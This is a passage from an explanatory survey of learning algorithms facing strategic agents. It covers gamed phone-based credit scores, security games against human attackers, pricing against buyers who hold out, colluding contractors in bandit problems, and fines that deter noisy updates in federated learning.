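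Because the researchers assigned the rules at random, they can attribute the differences in error to the rules. The stakes were also realistic, as the average weekly payout was close in size to a typical digital loan in Kenya. But the payments rose smoothly with the score, with no cut-off, so we can't learn from the experiment whether people would cluster at one. Phone use also predicted these traits poorly even before anyone gamed it, accounting for only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. And because the traits were fixed, every change people made in response to the rules was gaming, which isn't true for a lender whose applicants can also become better borrowers.

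Most organisations can't run an experiment like this before choosing a rule, so Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper way to estimate the costs of manipulation. They asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to various payments. The respondents thought manipulation would be easier than it was, and their estimates correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured costs. Even so, according to the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a rule for income built on the survey estimates would have achieved about 80% of the predicted gain from using the measured costs. For intelligence, using the survey estimates would have brought almost no gain.

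Björkegren and colleagues also used simulations to compare their method with retraining. With the phone data, retraining came close to the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse. In an artificial example where the most informative behaviour was the easiest to fake, the retrained rule alternated between relying heavily on that behaviour and hardly using it. At every round the new rule looked accurate on the data used to fit it but failed when people responded.

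### Human attackers in security games

Most tests of defences against human attackers use a simple online game. Three guards protect eight gates at random, with probabilities the defender commits to first, which makes this a leader-follower game. The player sees these probabilities, the reward for attacking an unguarded gate, the penalty for attacking a guarded one, and the defender's gains and losses, then picks one gate to attack.

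If players always chose the gate with the highest expected value, the defender could calculate the best probabilities directly. But people often choose the second- or third-best gate, where the defender may have much more to lose. Researchers have proposed two ways to deal with this.

One is to model the mistakes. Under quantal response, a standard model in economics, people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of attacking gate t is proportional to

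exp(λ × expected value of gate t)

where a higher λ means more rational attackers. Yang and colleagues built a defence on this model, with λ estimated at 0.76. An attacker is then about twice as likely to choose a gate as another worth one point less.

The other approach limits the damage from mistakes without trying to predict them. In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) proposed a defence called MATCH, which caps the defender's extra loss from any mistake at β times what the attacker loses by making it. If β is 1 and an attacker gives up two points by choosing a worse gate, the defender can lose at most two points more than if the attacker had chosen the best one. Setting β to zero gives the same guarantee as maximin, and a very large β gives the usual defence against a perfectly rational attacker. MATCH is less pessimistic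 than maximin because it assumes that the attacker loses from mistakes too.

Pita and colleagues compared the two defences in 104 versions of the game, with different rewards and penalties. Their 363 players, recruited through an online job site, played 8,823 games and earned bonuses for doing well. With β simply set to 1, MATCH did at least as well as the quantal-response defence in over 90% of the versions. Even carefully re-estimating λ from more data didn't bring the quantal-response defence level with MATCH.

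This looked like a strong argument for robust defences, but the fault turned out to lie partly in that particular model of behaviour. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the idea that people choose better options more often, but replaced expected value with a weighted sum:

−9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

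The penalty is a negative number, so a larger penalty makes the gate less attractive. In this formula, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters attackers as much as cutting the reward by about 2.7 points, whatever the gate is worth. For someone maximising expected value, the same increase would matter more when more was at stake. The formula is a strange way to combine probabilities and payoffs, but it described people much better than ordinary quantal response did. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 players in ten games, then tested the predictions on 100 other versions of the game. The predictions fitted the players' choices in 51% of those versions, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

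They then tested a defence based on the new model against MATCH in 22 versions of the game. They also tried improving MATCH, by measuring the attacker's losses with the new formula, by using the new model to choose β, or both. The table counts the versions in which one defence did significantly better than the other:

| Robust defence | Fitted model better | Robust defence better | No clear difference |
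| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATCH | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| MATCH with the new formula | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| MATCH with β chosen by the model | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| MATCH with both | 5 | 3 | 14 |

A good model of the attackers was valuable, but the robust defence, MATCH, could gain much of the same benefit. Once MATCH used the same information, the results were nearly even. The choice of defence would probably matter less in an ordinary selection of games, because Nguyen and colleagues chose these 22 versions so that the defences would protect the gates in noticeably different ways.

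Players in these games also know every probability and payoff exactly, which real attackers rarely do, and they risk nothing worse than a smaller bonus. To address one doubt about using online workers, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, who played more rationally than the online workers. The fitted defence, still using the weights estimated from online workers, significantly outperformed one that assumed perfect rationality, but its advantage over MATCH was smaller.

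The best description of human attackers also depends on the situation. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* compares models of people who look for chances to commit crimes as they go, and again finds that the weighted-sum model predicts behaviour much better than ordinary quantal response. Adding elements of prospect theory, an account of how people judge risks, improved the predictions further. But the players misjudged probabilities differently from how prospect theory describes, so a defender who relied on that part of the theory would have planned for the wrong mistakes.

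## Why a guarantee against every sequence can fail against a self-interested agent

Models of human behaviour are often wrong, so a learner that deals with people repeatedly might instead use a method that works however they behave. Such methods come from online learning, the study of learners that make a new choice in each round. The standard guarantee limits external regret, which is how far the learner's total performance falls short of the best fixed rule's on the same sequence of behaviour. Whatever that sequence is, regret grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, T, typically in proportion to √T. Over many rounds, the learner therefore does almost as well per round, on average, as the best fixed rule.

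A guarantee that holds for every sequence also holds for the sequences that self-interested agents produce, but the learner can still earn almost nothing.

### The two formulas

Let rₜ be the rule the learner uses in round t, yₜ what the agent does in response, and u the learner's payoff. Let bₜ(r) be what the agent would have done if the learner had used rule r. With every sum running over all T rounds:

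external regret = max over r of Σ u(r, yₜ) − Σ u(rₜ, yₜ)

strategic regret = max over r of Σ u(r, bₜ(r)) − Σ u(rₜ, yₜ)

The formulas for external and strategic regret differ only in the first term, which uses the agents' actual behaviour in external regret and their response to the new rule in strategic regret. The two are equal if behaviour doesn't depend on the rule, as when a farmer chooses crops and the "agent" is the weather.

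### A buyer who holds out for a low price

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, showed how much the two measures can differ. Their motivating example was exchanges that auction advertising space on a web page as it loads. Many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the seller in effect sets a price, which the bidder accepts or rejects.

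In advertising auctions, a few specialist firms bid on behalf of many companies and meet the same seller billions of times a day. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with eBay, where most people bid in at most a few auctions and have no reason to think about the site's future prices.

Suppose a buyer values each advertising slot at 0.8, and the seller, who doesn't know this, sets a price in each of 10,000 rounds. A truthful buyer accepts any price up to 0.8, so a good learning algorithm soon charges about 0.8 and earns nearly 8,000. A shrewder buyer refuses every price above 0.1. The algorithm finds that higher prices bring in nothing and settles at about 0.1, which limits revenue to 1,000. If it earns 800 in total, its regrets are:

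| Measure | Best fixed price | What that price would have earned | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External regret | 0.1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Strategic regret | 0.8 | 8,000 | 7,200 |

The seller has done well by the first measure, since no fixed price would have earned much more from a buyer who refuses everything above 0.1. The second measure takes into account that the buyer refused only because refusing brought the price down. If the price had been 0.8 in every round whatever the buyer did, the buyer would have gained nothing by refusing.

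The buyer makes at least 0.7 on every purchase, whereas it would have made almost nothing by being truthful. A better learning algorithm is worse for the seller, because an algorithm with lower external regret drops the price sooner.

In 2012, Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret to repair external regret for opponents who adapt. It compares the learner's result with what would have happened if the learner had acted differently throughout and the opponent had reacted according to its existing strategy. Amin and colleagues point out that this doesn't help here, because the buyer, whose strategy is to refuse any price above 0.1, would also have refused 0.8 in every round. Under strategic regret, the buyer can instead choose a new strategy once it knows how the seller will set prices.

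Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares how fast regret grows in different pricing problems. In one of them, buyers disguise the features that the seller uses to set prices. The seller's regret grows in proportion to T if the seller ignores the disguise, but only in proportion to √T if the seller corrects for it.

### Using the buyer's impatience

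The buyer's plan has a cost, because it gives up profitable purchases early on to get lower prices later. Amin and colleagues' remedy relies on buyers who mind waiting more than sellers do. This is often true in advertising, since an advert for a new film is worth little long after the release. They multiply the buyer's gain in round t by a discount factor γₜ, which never rises over time, and call the sum of these factors the buyer's horizon:

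T_γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_T

If each round counts 0.9 times as much to the buyer as the one before, the buyer's horizon is about 10 rounds, however long the game lasts. With a factor of 0.99, it is about 100. A fully patient buyer's horizon is all T rounds.

Their simplest algorithm starts with a price of 1, lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, and leaves it unchanged after a sale. They prove that once a buyer starts buying, it never stops, so its only decision is when to start. An impatient buyer gains little by waiting when the price falls slowly. With the right percentage, strategic regret is at most proportional to T_γ√T.

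In the example with 10,000 rounds, the price should fall by about 1% after each refusal. We can then work out what buyers who value a slot at 0.8 will do:

| Buyer | Refusals | Price paid afterwards | Seller's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful | 23 | 0.795 | About 7,940 |
| Discounts each round by 0.9 | 32 | 0.727 | About 7,250 |
| Fully patient | 481 | 0.008 | About 80 |

The impatient buyer holds out only nine rounds longer than the truthful one. The fully patient buyer waits until the price is close to zero, and the seller would have earned far more by charging a fixed price of 0.5 instead of learning.

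When the buyer's value changes randomly from round to round, Amin and colleagues use an algorithm that works in phases. In each phase the seller first tries every price a fixed number of times, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie in the second part, because its answers there don't affect later prices. Lying in the first part can lower the price in the second, but the longer the first part lasts, the more purchases the buyer misses by lying. The first part therefore has to be longer than the seller would need just to get accurate estimates.

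### Why full patience makes learning useless

No pricing algorithm does well against every fully patient buyer. Amin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some buyer causes a strategic regret of at least T_γ/12. For a fully patient buyer the bound is T/12, where T is the number of rounds, so regret grows at least in proportion to T.

The proof turns the repeated game into a single sale. The buyer states a value, and the seller simulates how a buyer with that value would play against the algorithm. The seller then picks one of the simulated rounds at random, with probabilities proportional to the discount factors, and carries out its outcome. A buyer who states a false value gets the results of a strategy that is best for a buyer with a different value, so honesty is in the buyer's interest. But a seller who doesn't know the value can't design a single sale that collects nearly all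 of it from every possible buyer. Some buyer always keeps a substantial share, so the algorithm must also fall short in the repeated game.

Zuo (2026), in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, describes the underlying conflict. To charge more to buyers with high values, the seller has to make it unattractive for them to pose as buyers with low values. It can do so only by giving up some sales to buyers whose values really are low.

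A seller can still find out what a fully patient buyer would pay by setting every price at random. The buyer's answers then have no effect on prices, so it has no reason to lie and its answers soon reveal its value. But if the seller uses the answers to set prices, the buyer will answer differently.

These lower bounds concern the worst case for the learner. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) studies the average case in leader-follower games and finds that in most of them, an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed, strategic follower.

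### Faster learning from an impatient buyer

If the buyer is impatient and its value never changes, the seller can do much better than √T. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) reviews work on this case, including Drutsa's own 2017 algorithm, whose strategic regret grows only like log log T. The value of log log T is about 2.2 for 10,000 rounds and 3.3 for a trillion. No algorithm that offers a single price in each round can improve on this growth rate, even against a truthful buyer.

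The algorithm penalises a refusal by repeating the refused price for several rounds before lowering it. A buyer who would profit at that price must then give up several purchases to get a lower one, and an impatient buyer will do this only if the good is worth not much more to it than the price. The seller can therefore put an upper limit on the buyer's value even if the refusal was a lie.

Drutsa extended the result to several bidders, who are harder to predict because they don't know what their rivals will do. The seller deals with one bidder in each round by setting prohibitive minimum prices for the others. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) shows that when the items for sale also differ from one another, learning with low regret is computationally hard even if all the buyers are truthful.

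Zuo removed the dependence on T altogether by offering two options instead of one price. Suppose the seller knows that the buyer's value lies between 0.6 and 1. It offers the item for certain at 0.68, or a 60% chance of the item for 0.36. A buyer who values the item at 0.9 gains 0.22 from the first option and 0.18 from the second, so it takes the first. A buyer with a value of 0.7 gains 0.02 or 0.06 and takes the second. In general, if the value lies between a and a + δ, the options are

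- the item for certain, at a price of a + δ²/2
- the item with probability 1 − δ, at a price of (1 − δ)a

A buyer who thinks only about the current round prefers the first option exactly when the buyer's value is above the midpoint, so each choice halves the range of possible values. The seller offers each choice over enough rounds to make lying unprofitable.

This works better than a single price because the seller no longer loses a whole sale when it learns that the value is low. As the range narrows, the second option approaches a certain sale at nearly the right price. Strategic regret is at most proportional to T_γ, however long the game lasts. Zuo also proves a lower bound proportional to T_γ for menus, so only the constant could be improved.

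### Contractors who share the market

Other learners besides sellers face this problem. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses one of several options ("arms") in each round and sees only the payoff from that one. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) treat each arm as a self-interested agent, such as a contractor who produces some value when hired and decides how much of it to hand over to the employer.

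In one example, one contractor produces 1 each time and the other 0.8. The employer uses EXP3, a standard algorithm with low external regret. If the contractors compete, the better one hands over slightly more than 0.8 and gets nearly all the work. If both hand over nothing, the employer sees no difference between them and hires each about half the time.

| Average gain per round | Better contractor | Other contractor | Employer |
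| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They compete | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both hand over nothing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Both contractors prefer to collude. The employer's external regret is then zero, because no fixed choice of contractor would have brought in anything either.

The collusion lasts only if neither contractor can gain much by undercutting the other. Suppose two contractors each produce 1 and can see what the other hands over. Each hands over nothing until the other hands over something, and everything from then on. After one of them breaks the agreement, it can profit only when the employer hires it even though its rival would have handed over more. Each such profit adds the same amount to the employer's external regret, so the defector can gain very little from a low-regret employer. The guarantee that protects the employer from an adversary therefore helps to sustain the collusion.

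Contractors can also collude when they see only who gets hired. Those who have had less than their share of the work hand over a tiny amount to the employer, which draws the employer back to them and keeps the shares even.

Braverman and colleagues prove that for every algorithm with low enough external regret, some groups of contractors have an approximate equilibrium in which the employer's average revenue per round shrinks towards zero. In an approximate equilibrium, no contractor can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by changing strategy. With two contractors, an equilibrium this bad for the employer exists for almost any pair of productivities. With K contractors, it exists if the runner-up's output is at most a fraction 1/K below the best one's. These games may have other equilibria that are better for the employer, but Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a low-regret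 employer could earn a good income in one of them.

Their alternative gives up low external regret and borrows from second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid:

1. The employer hires each contractor once, and each states its average productivity by handing over that amount.
2. The employer tells the contractor with the highest figure to hand over the second-highest figure in every round, and stops hiring it if it ever fails to. If it complies to the end, it gets one round in which it can keep everything.
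3. At the end, every contractor gets some rounds in which it can keep everything. A higher figure in step 1 earns more of these rounds.

The last step makes honesty the best strategy, whatever the other contractors do. A contractor with average productivity μ who states a figure w pays w at the start and later gets a number of free rounds equal to log w plus a constant, each worth μ on average. Its net gain is therefore μ log w − w plus a constant, which is highest when w = μ. In the example, the better contractor hands over 0.8 in nearly every round and keeps 0.2. Braverman and colleagues show that no mechanism of this kind can guarantee more than the second-highest productivity.

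A modified version works when some contractors are strategic and others hand over all they produce, even if the employer can't tell which are which. It earns the employer about as much as the best honest contractor or the second-best strategic one produces, whichever is higher.

Both versions do all their learning at the start, so they fail if the contractors' productivity changes later. An algorithm with low external regret would handle such changes better if the contractors were honest. The basic mechanism also works only if contractors can hand over more than they produced in a round. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) removes this requirement with a method that gradually eliminates the weaker contractors and pays bonuses for truthful reports.

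### When both kinds of regret can't be low

In principle, a learner might keep both kinds of regret low and so be safe under either assumption. Chen and colleagues prove that this is sometimes impossible. Their proof uses two rules, A and B, and agents who can alter their features slightly. The table shows the share of agents whom each rule would misclassify:

| | Agents respond to A | Agents respond to B |
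| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule A | 20% | 90% |
| Rule B | 5% | 25% |

The learner can only experience the 20% and 25% error rates, because agents respond to the rule it actually uses. A is therefore the better rule, with 2,000 errors in 10,000 rounds instead of 2,500. But always using A gives the learner an external regret of 1,500, because B would have made only 500 errors on the same data. Always using B gives it an external regret of zero, since A would have made 9,000 errors on that data, but a strategic regret of 500. Using each rule half the time doesn't help, since it gives an external regret of 750 and a strategic regret of 250.

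The figures are misleading because they come from agents who adapted to the other rule. Three-quarters of the agents are qualified people whom B accepts as they are, but who need to make a small change to satisfy A. When the learner uses B, they have no reason to make that change, so A appears to reject them all. When the learner uses A, the unqualified agents have no reason to adapt to B, so B appears to reject them. If the learner switched to B, they would adapt and be accepted.

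The example has only two rules, and Chen and colleagues chose them to produce the conflict, so we can't use it to estimate how often the conflict occurs in real problems. A lender can check for the same conflict by testing whether a new rule that did well on old applications still does well once applicants know about it.

The GRINDER algorithm aims for low strategic regret and uses old data only where it is reliable. If a lender's applicants can change their scores by at most 100 points, someone who presents 750 has a true score between 650 and 850. Under any other rule, they would have presented a score between 550 and 950. The lender can be sure that they would have passed any threshold below 550 and failed any above 950, but it learns nothing about thresholds in between. This reasoning relies only on the limit on changes, so it would hold even if applicants responded irrationally.

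### Delaying the use of feedback

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned the use of impatience into a general method. The learner waits D rounds before it acts on anything the agent does. If payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts each round by γ, then the most that the agent can gain later by misleading the learner now is

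γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9 and D = 50, this is about 0.05. The agent therefore never gives up more than 0.05 in the current round, which makes its action an approximate best response. A buyer who values an item at 0.8 will accept a price of 0.7, because refusing would cost 0.1 now and gain at most 0.05 later. It might still lie about prices between 0.75 and 0.85.

The learner treats these remaining lies as errors chosen by an adversary and uses an algorithm that withstands small errors of any kind. The method therefore combines both assumptions. Self-interest limits how far the agent will depart from its best response, and worst-case methods handle whatever it does within that limit.

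The form of the errors depends on the problem. In pricing, a small lie does limited damage because it only slightly changes how much the buyer seems to value the item. In a security game, an attacker who is nearly indifferent between two targets can choose either and lose almost nothing, but one choice may be far worse for the defender. The defender's algorithm must therefore allow for arbitrary answers near such ties. Haghtalab and colleagues designed one that needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of targets, n. The best earlier method, which assumed exact best responses, needed up to about n³ rounds.

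Waiting slows learning. A simple way to implement a delay is to run D copies of an algorithm in rotation, but this can multiply regret by D. In several problems it is better to plan a batch of actions, carry them out and update only at the end. For pricing, the regret is then roughly √T + T_γ, so the buyer's patience, measured by T_γ, adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

A more patient agent requires a longer delay. With γ = 0.99, the learner must wait about 760 rounds to limit the possible gain to 0.05. No delay works against a fully patient agent, as we would expect from the lower bound of T/12. In some problems, a learner that doesn't know γ can run several copies of the algorithm with increasingly long delays and keep only the conclusions they share, although this increases regret.

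### People who apply only once

Most loan applicants have no reason to manipulate a lender's future decisions, because they won't be there to benefit, but they may still game the current rule. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, model this case with an adversary who chooses who applies in each round and applicants who each act in their own interest. The learner knows which changes applicants can make to their features, but sees only the features they present.

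Even simple problems become hard to learn when people can change their features. Suppose there are 100 possible rules, each accepting a single profile. If features were fixed, a learner could find the correct rule after at most one mistake, by rejecting everyone until it wrongly rejected somebody. But suppose the same unqualified applicant comes back in every round and can imitate any profile except the one that the correct rule accepts. Then every wrong rule the learner tries accepts this applicant, and the mistake eliminates only that rule. A learner restricted to these 100 rules makes at least 25 mistakes on average over 50 or more rounds.

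The halving algorithm can fail for a similar reason. It follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far, so when agents don't game it, each mistake it makes eliminates at least half of those rules. Podimata notes that against strategic agents it may keep making mistakes forever.

Hutton and colleagues solve this by occasionally accepting everyone. Applicants then have no need to change their features, so the learner sees the true ones and can work out how every rule would have treated each applicant. With 100 rules and 10,000 applicants, the algorithm accepts everyone about 2% of the time. It also learns from rejections. Applicants in this model alter their features only when that will get them accepted, so a rejected applicant must have presented their true features.

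With n rules to choose from, strategic regret then grows in proportion to √(T log n), the same rate as when nobody games the rules. The best earlier bound grew roughly like T^(3/4). The result assumes the learner eventually finds out whether each applicant was qualified, including those it rejected. Most lenders never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so the result is less useful to them than to a spam filter, whose users can correct its mistakes.

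The learner also has to announce each rule before the applicant responds. If it draws rules at random and keeps the draws secret, its regret can grow in proportion to T. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students might when universities publish only last year's cut-offs. If each past rule counts for 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the learner can make about ten times as many mistakes in the worst case as it would if it announced its rules. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of profiles that people can alter to look like the same one.

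Secrecy causes this damage partly by making rejections less informative. Someone who changes their features to meet last year's rule may still be rejected, so the learner can no longer assume that the people it rejects have shown their true features.

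## Making honest reports pay

In the last section, learners used delays and rewards for honesty to stop buyers and contractors from misleading them. The same problem arises when participants supply the data themselves, as when rival firms train a model together or people rate a chatbot's answers. The worst-case approach is to limit the damage that bad data does. The learner can also remove participants' reasons for sending bad data, but only if they have reasons it can change.

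### What robust averaging guarantees

In federated learning, participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends everyone the current model. Each participant uses its own data to work out how the model should change and sends back this "update". The server then applies the average of the updates.

A single participant can control this average, as Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) note in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. If nine firms send updates that add up to 9, the tenth can make the average −100 by sending −1,009. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may deviate from the protocol in any way, whether through malice or malfunction.

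The usual defence is to replace the average with something that extreme values can't drag far, such as the median, or the average of what remains after discarding the highest and lowest values. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, analyse rules that meet a common standard. If up to b of the N participants are Byzantine, the rule's output must satisfy

(output − honest average)² ≤ κ × spread of the honest updates

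The spread is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their average. The output is therefore exact if all honest participants agree, and may be further off the more they differ. No rule can have a κ below b/(N − 2b).

To see why, suppose two of ten participants may be Byzantine, and the server receives eight 0s and two 1s. If the 1s are false, the honest updates are all 0, so the output has to be 0. But two of the 0s may be false instead. The server receives identical messages either way, so it has to output 0 in this case too. The honest average is now 1/4 and the spread is 3/16, so the squared error is 1/16, a third of the spread. The formula gives the same figure, 2/(10 − 4).

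When honest participants have different data, this confusion leaves an error that no amount of training removes. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proves that with Byzantine participants present, no algorithm can be sure of reaching the best model, however long it runs. An odd-looking update may come from a saboteur or from an honest participant with unusual data. Ruan and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on the remaining error, which is proportional to

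κG²/(1 − κB²)

Here G reflects how far apart the honest participants' ideal models are, and B reflects how much their updates differ in scale. Differences in data also reduce the share of Byzantine participants that any method can withstand. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows that the limit falls from one half to 1/(2 + B²), which is one third when B is 1.

Some error remains even if everyone draws data from the same source. Suppose N participants each have s examples and want to estimate a single number, and each is Byzantine with probability α. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves that the error of any method is at least of the order of

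α/√s + 1/√(sN)

If each participant has 100 examples and one participant in ten is Byzantine, then, ignoring constant factors, the 1/√(sN) term falls from 0.03 with ten participants to 0.001 with 10,000. The α/√s term stays at 0.01 however many people join, so adding participants beyond about 100 hardly improves the guarantee.

Large systems face another danger because the server usually consults only some participants each round, and a small sample may contain a Byzantine majority. If 10% of participants are Byzantine and the server picks just one at random each round, it has about a 0.5% chance of never picking a Byzantine participant in 50 rounds. Allouah and colleagues calculate how large the sample must be to make a Byzantine majority unlikely.

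### Rivals who add noise

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, consider firms that compete for the same customers. These firms can improve their models by learning from each other's data, but each also gains if its rivals' models are worse than its own, which gives it a reason to send bad data.

In their simplest model, N firms all want to estimate the same average, such as what a typical customer spends. Each sends the average of its own sample to a server, which averages the messages and returns the result. A firm's reward is

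average squared error of the other firms − λ × its own squared error

where λ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy.

Suppose a firm adds random noise with variance a² to its message. The server's average moves by 1/N of the noise, so the other firms' squared errors rise by a²/N². The firm knows what noise it added and can subtract the effect from the average it gets back, so its own estimate is as good as before. Its payoff therefore rises by a²/N², and adding more noise raises it further. The other firms can protect themselves by relying more on their own data, but as long as they use the shared average at all, some firm benefits from adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which every firm's manipulation is finite.

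The outcome is less bleak if firms can add only so much noise before their reports become implausible. Suppose the variance of the noise can't exceed that of an honest firm's sample average, which we set to 1. In equilibrium, every firm adds as much noise as it can. With ten firms, each then has an expected squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.10 if all were honest and 1 if each worked alone.

### A penalty that makes noise unprofitable

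Dorner and colleagues' remedy is to fine each firm C times the squared distance between its message and the average of all the messages, and to share each fine equally among the other firms. Adding noise then has two effects on a firm's payments:

- Its own fine rises by C·a²(N − 1)²/N², because its message moves by the whole of the noise and the average by only 1/N of it.
- The other firms' fines also rise, because the average has moved away from them. The firm's share of that extra money is C·a²/N².

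The net cost of the noise is therefore

C·a²((N − 1)² − 1)/N²

This exceeds the gain of a²/N² whenever C is greater than 1/((N − 1)² − 1), whatever the amount of noise. The threshold is 1/80 for ten firms and 1/3 for three. With ten firms and C = 1/40, a firm that adds noise with a variance of 4 gains 0.04 and loses 0.08.

The server doesn't need the true average or information about how much any firm cares about accuracy. If every firm is honest, the expected payments cancel out, and each firm's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as it would if the firms cooperated. The error that Byzantine participants force on the learner disappears.

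The fine is a form of peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 for online ratings. Their method pays a rater according to how well the rating helps predict what others report, so nobody needs to know the truth. According to *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), peer prediction makes honesty the best policy if everyone starts from the same beliefs, but this assumption is unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. The paper proves that a large and varied pool of participants can make up for differences in belief.

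Peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium, but usually not the only one. Dorner and colleagues argue that firms would struggle to coordinate on a dishonest equilibrium. They also cite a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which human raters ended up using dishonest strategies even though an honest equilibrium existed.

A participant's reward also has to depend on data that the participant didn't supply. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) rewards data owners according to how well a model predicts a set of test cases. In its experiments, an owner whose own cases were in the test set could raise its reward by submitting invented data that only that owner could predict. When the test set excluded the owner's cases, honest reporting usually earned the highest reward, though on one dataset an owner could still gain by submitting copies of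 its data.

### How the penalty performed

Dorner and colleagues simulated the fine on two tasks, recognising characters written by 3,597 people and judging the sentiment of Twitter posts. Both involve training neural networks, which their theory does not cover. In each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen participants sent updates. A third of the participants could add noise, and their reward was the error of the final model minus their net fines.

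| | Handwriting | Twitter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when everyone is honest | 86% | 68% |
| Rise in the model's loss from noise | 0.042 (noise level 9) | 0.079 (noise level 5) |
| Largest C used | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Net fine that 90% of honest participants stay below at that C | 0.006 | 0.034 |

With a large enough C, the most profitable amount of noise was close to zero on both tasks. On handwriting, a C of 0.00005 was enough to deter the noise in the table. The fine can therefore outweigh the damage in a realistic training run. But the simulation assumes that firms value a rise in the model's loss in the same units as money, so it doesn't show how real firms would behave.

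The simulation also tested robust averaging on its own. Replacing the average with the median made a given amount of noise less harmful, but participants could do as much damage as before by adding more noise, so adding noise was still profitable. Fines removed the profit under the median too.

A malicious firm might care only about hurting its rivals. The threshold of 1/80 doesn't depend on λ, so the fine deters even a firm that hardly cares about its own accuracy, as long as it values money as much as the others do. If it values harming its rivals w times as much as money, C has to exceed w/80. No fine deters a firm that doesn't care about money, and a plain average gives that firm unlimited influence. The fine also works with the median, so the server can guard against such a firm by using both.

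Dorner and colleagues also designed a version without payments, in which the server returns a noisier average to any firm whose message looks suspicious. Their original theorem omitted an assumption, which they discovered when they used a language model to try to translate their results into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A firm that ignores the server's average isn't harmed by noise in it, so it can send as much noise as it likes and ruin everyone else's estimate. The corrected theorem therefore assumes a limit on how much weight each firm gives to its own data.

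Raising C relaxes that limit but makes the shared average less useful, because honest messages also differ from the average and bring noise in return. We can work out the trade-off for ten firms with λ equal to 1, again setting the squared error of working alone to 1:

| C | Most weight a firm may give its own data | Squared error when all are honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 31% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.55 |

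The missing assumption rules out firms that take part only to do damage. Punishing participants by giving them a worse model works only if they want a good one.

### When honest participants have different data

A fine for being far from the average also falls on honest participants with unusual data. Dorner and colleagues warn that some would pay large sums through bad luck. Others would stay away because they expect to be fined, though their data may be what the model most needs. They recommend keeping C low and using the scheme only among firms, not individuals. They also expect it to fail against a large group of colluding firms, which could shift the average towards themselves and reduce their fines.

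Differences in data also give participants a new reason to cheat. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, show that firms which wish their partners no harm can still gain by exaggerating. In one example, four firms train a model with a single adjustable number. Their ideal values for it are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the third firm's loss rises three times as fast as the others' when the number is wrong. The first firm can pull the result towards 0 by tripling its updates:

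| | First firm honest | First firm triples its updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final value | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| First firm's loss | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| Third firm's loss | 3.69 | 5.39 |

Chakarov and colleagues therefore charge for the size of an update instead of its distance from the average. In each round a firm pays

C × (its squared update size − the average squared update size of the others)

The payments again add up to zero across firms. A firm with unusual data pays nothing extra for pulling the model in an unusual direction if its updates are about as large as everyone else's. If the other firms are honest, a firm's best response is close to honesty, and a higher C brings it closer. For a fixed degree of difference between firms, the limit on what any firm pays falls in proportion to 1/N.

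In simulations on handwriting, Twitter posts and text from Shakespeare, one of three participants inflated its updates. The payments removed the gain from inflating on all three tasks, although that gain was already small on the Twitter task. They also worked when the server used the median, which by itself reduced the effect of inflated updates.

This scheme offers little protection against a saboteur. A firm that reverses the sign of its update pays the same in that round as an honest one, because the update is still the same size. A firm that sends only zeros receives money from the others. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that no firm shrinks its update. The payments suit participants who want the model to work well for themselves and are tempted to exaggerate their updates.

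### Labellers who steer a model

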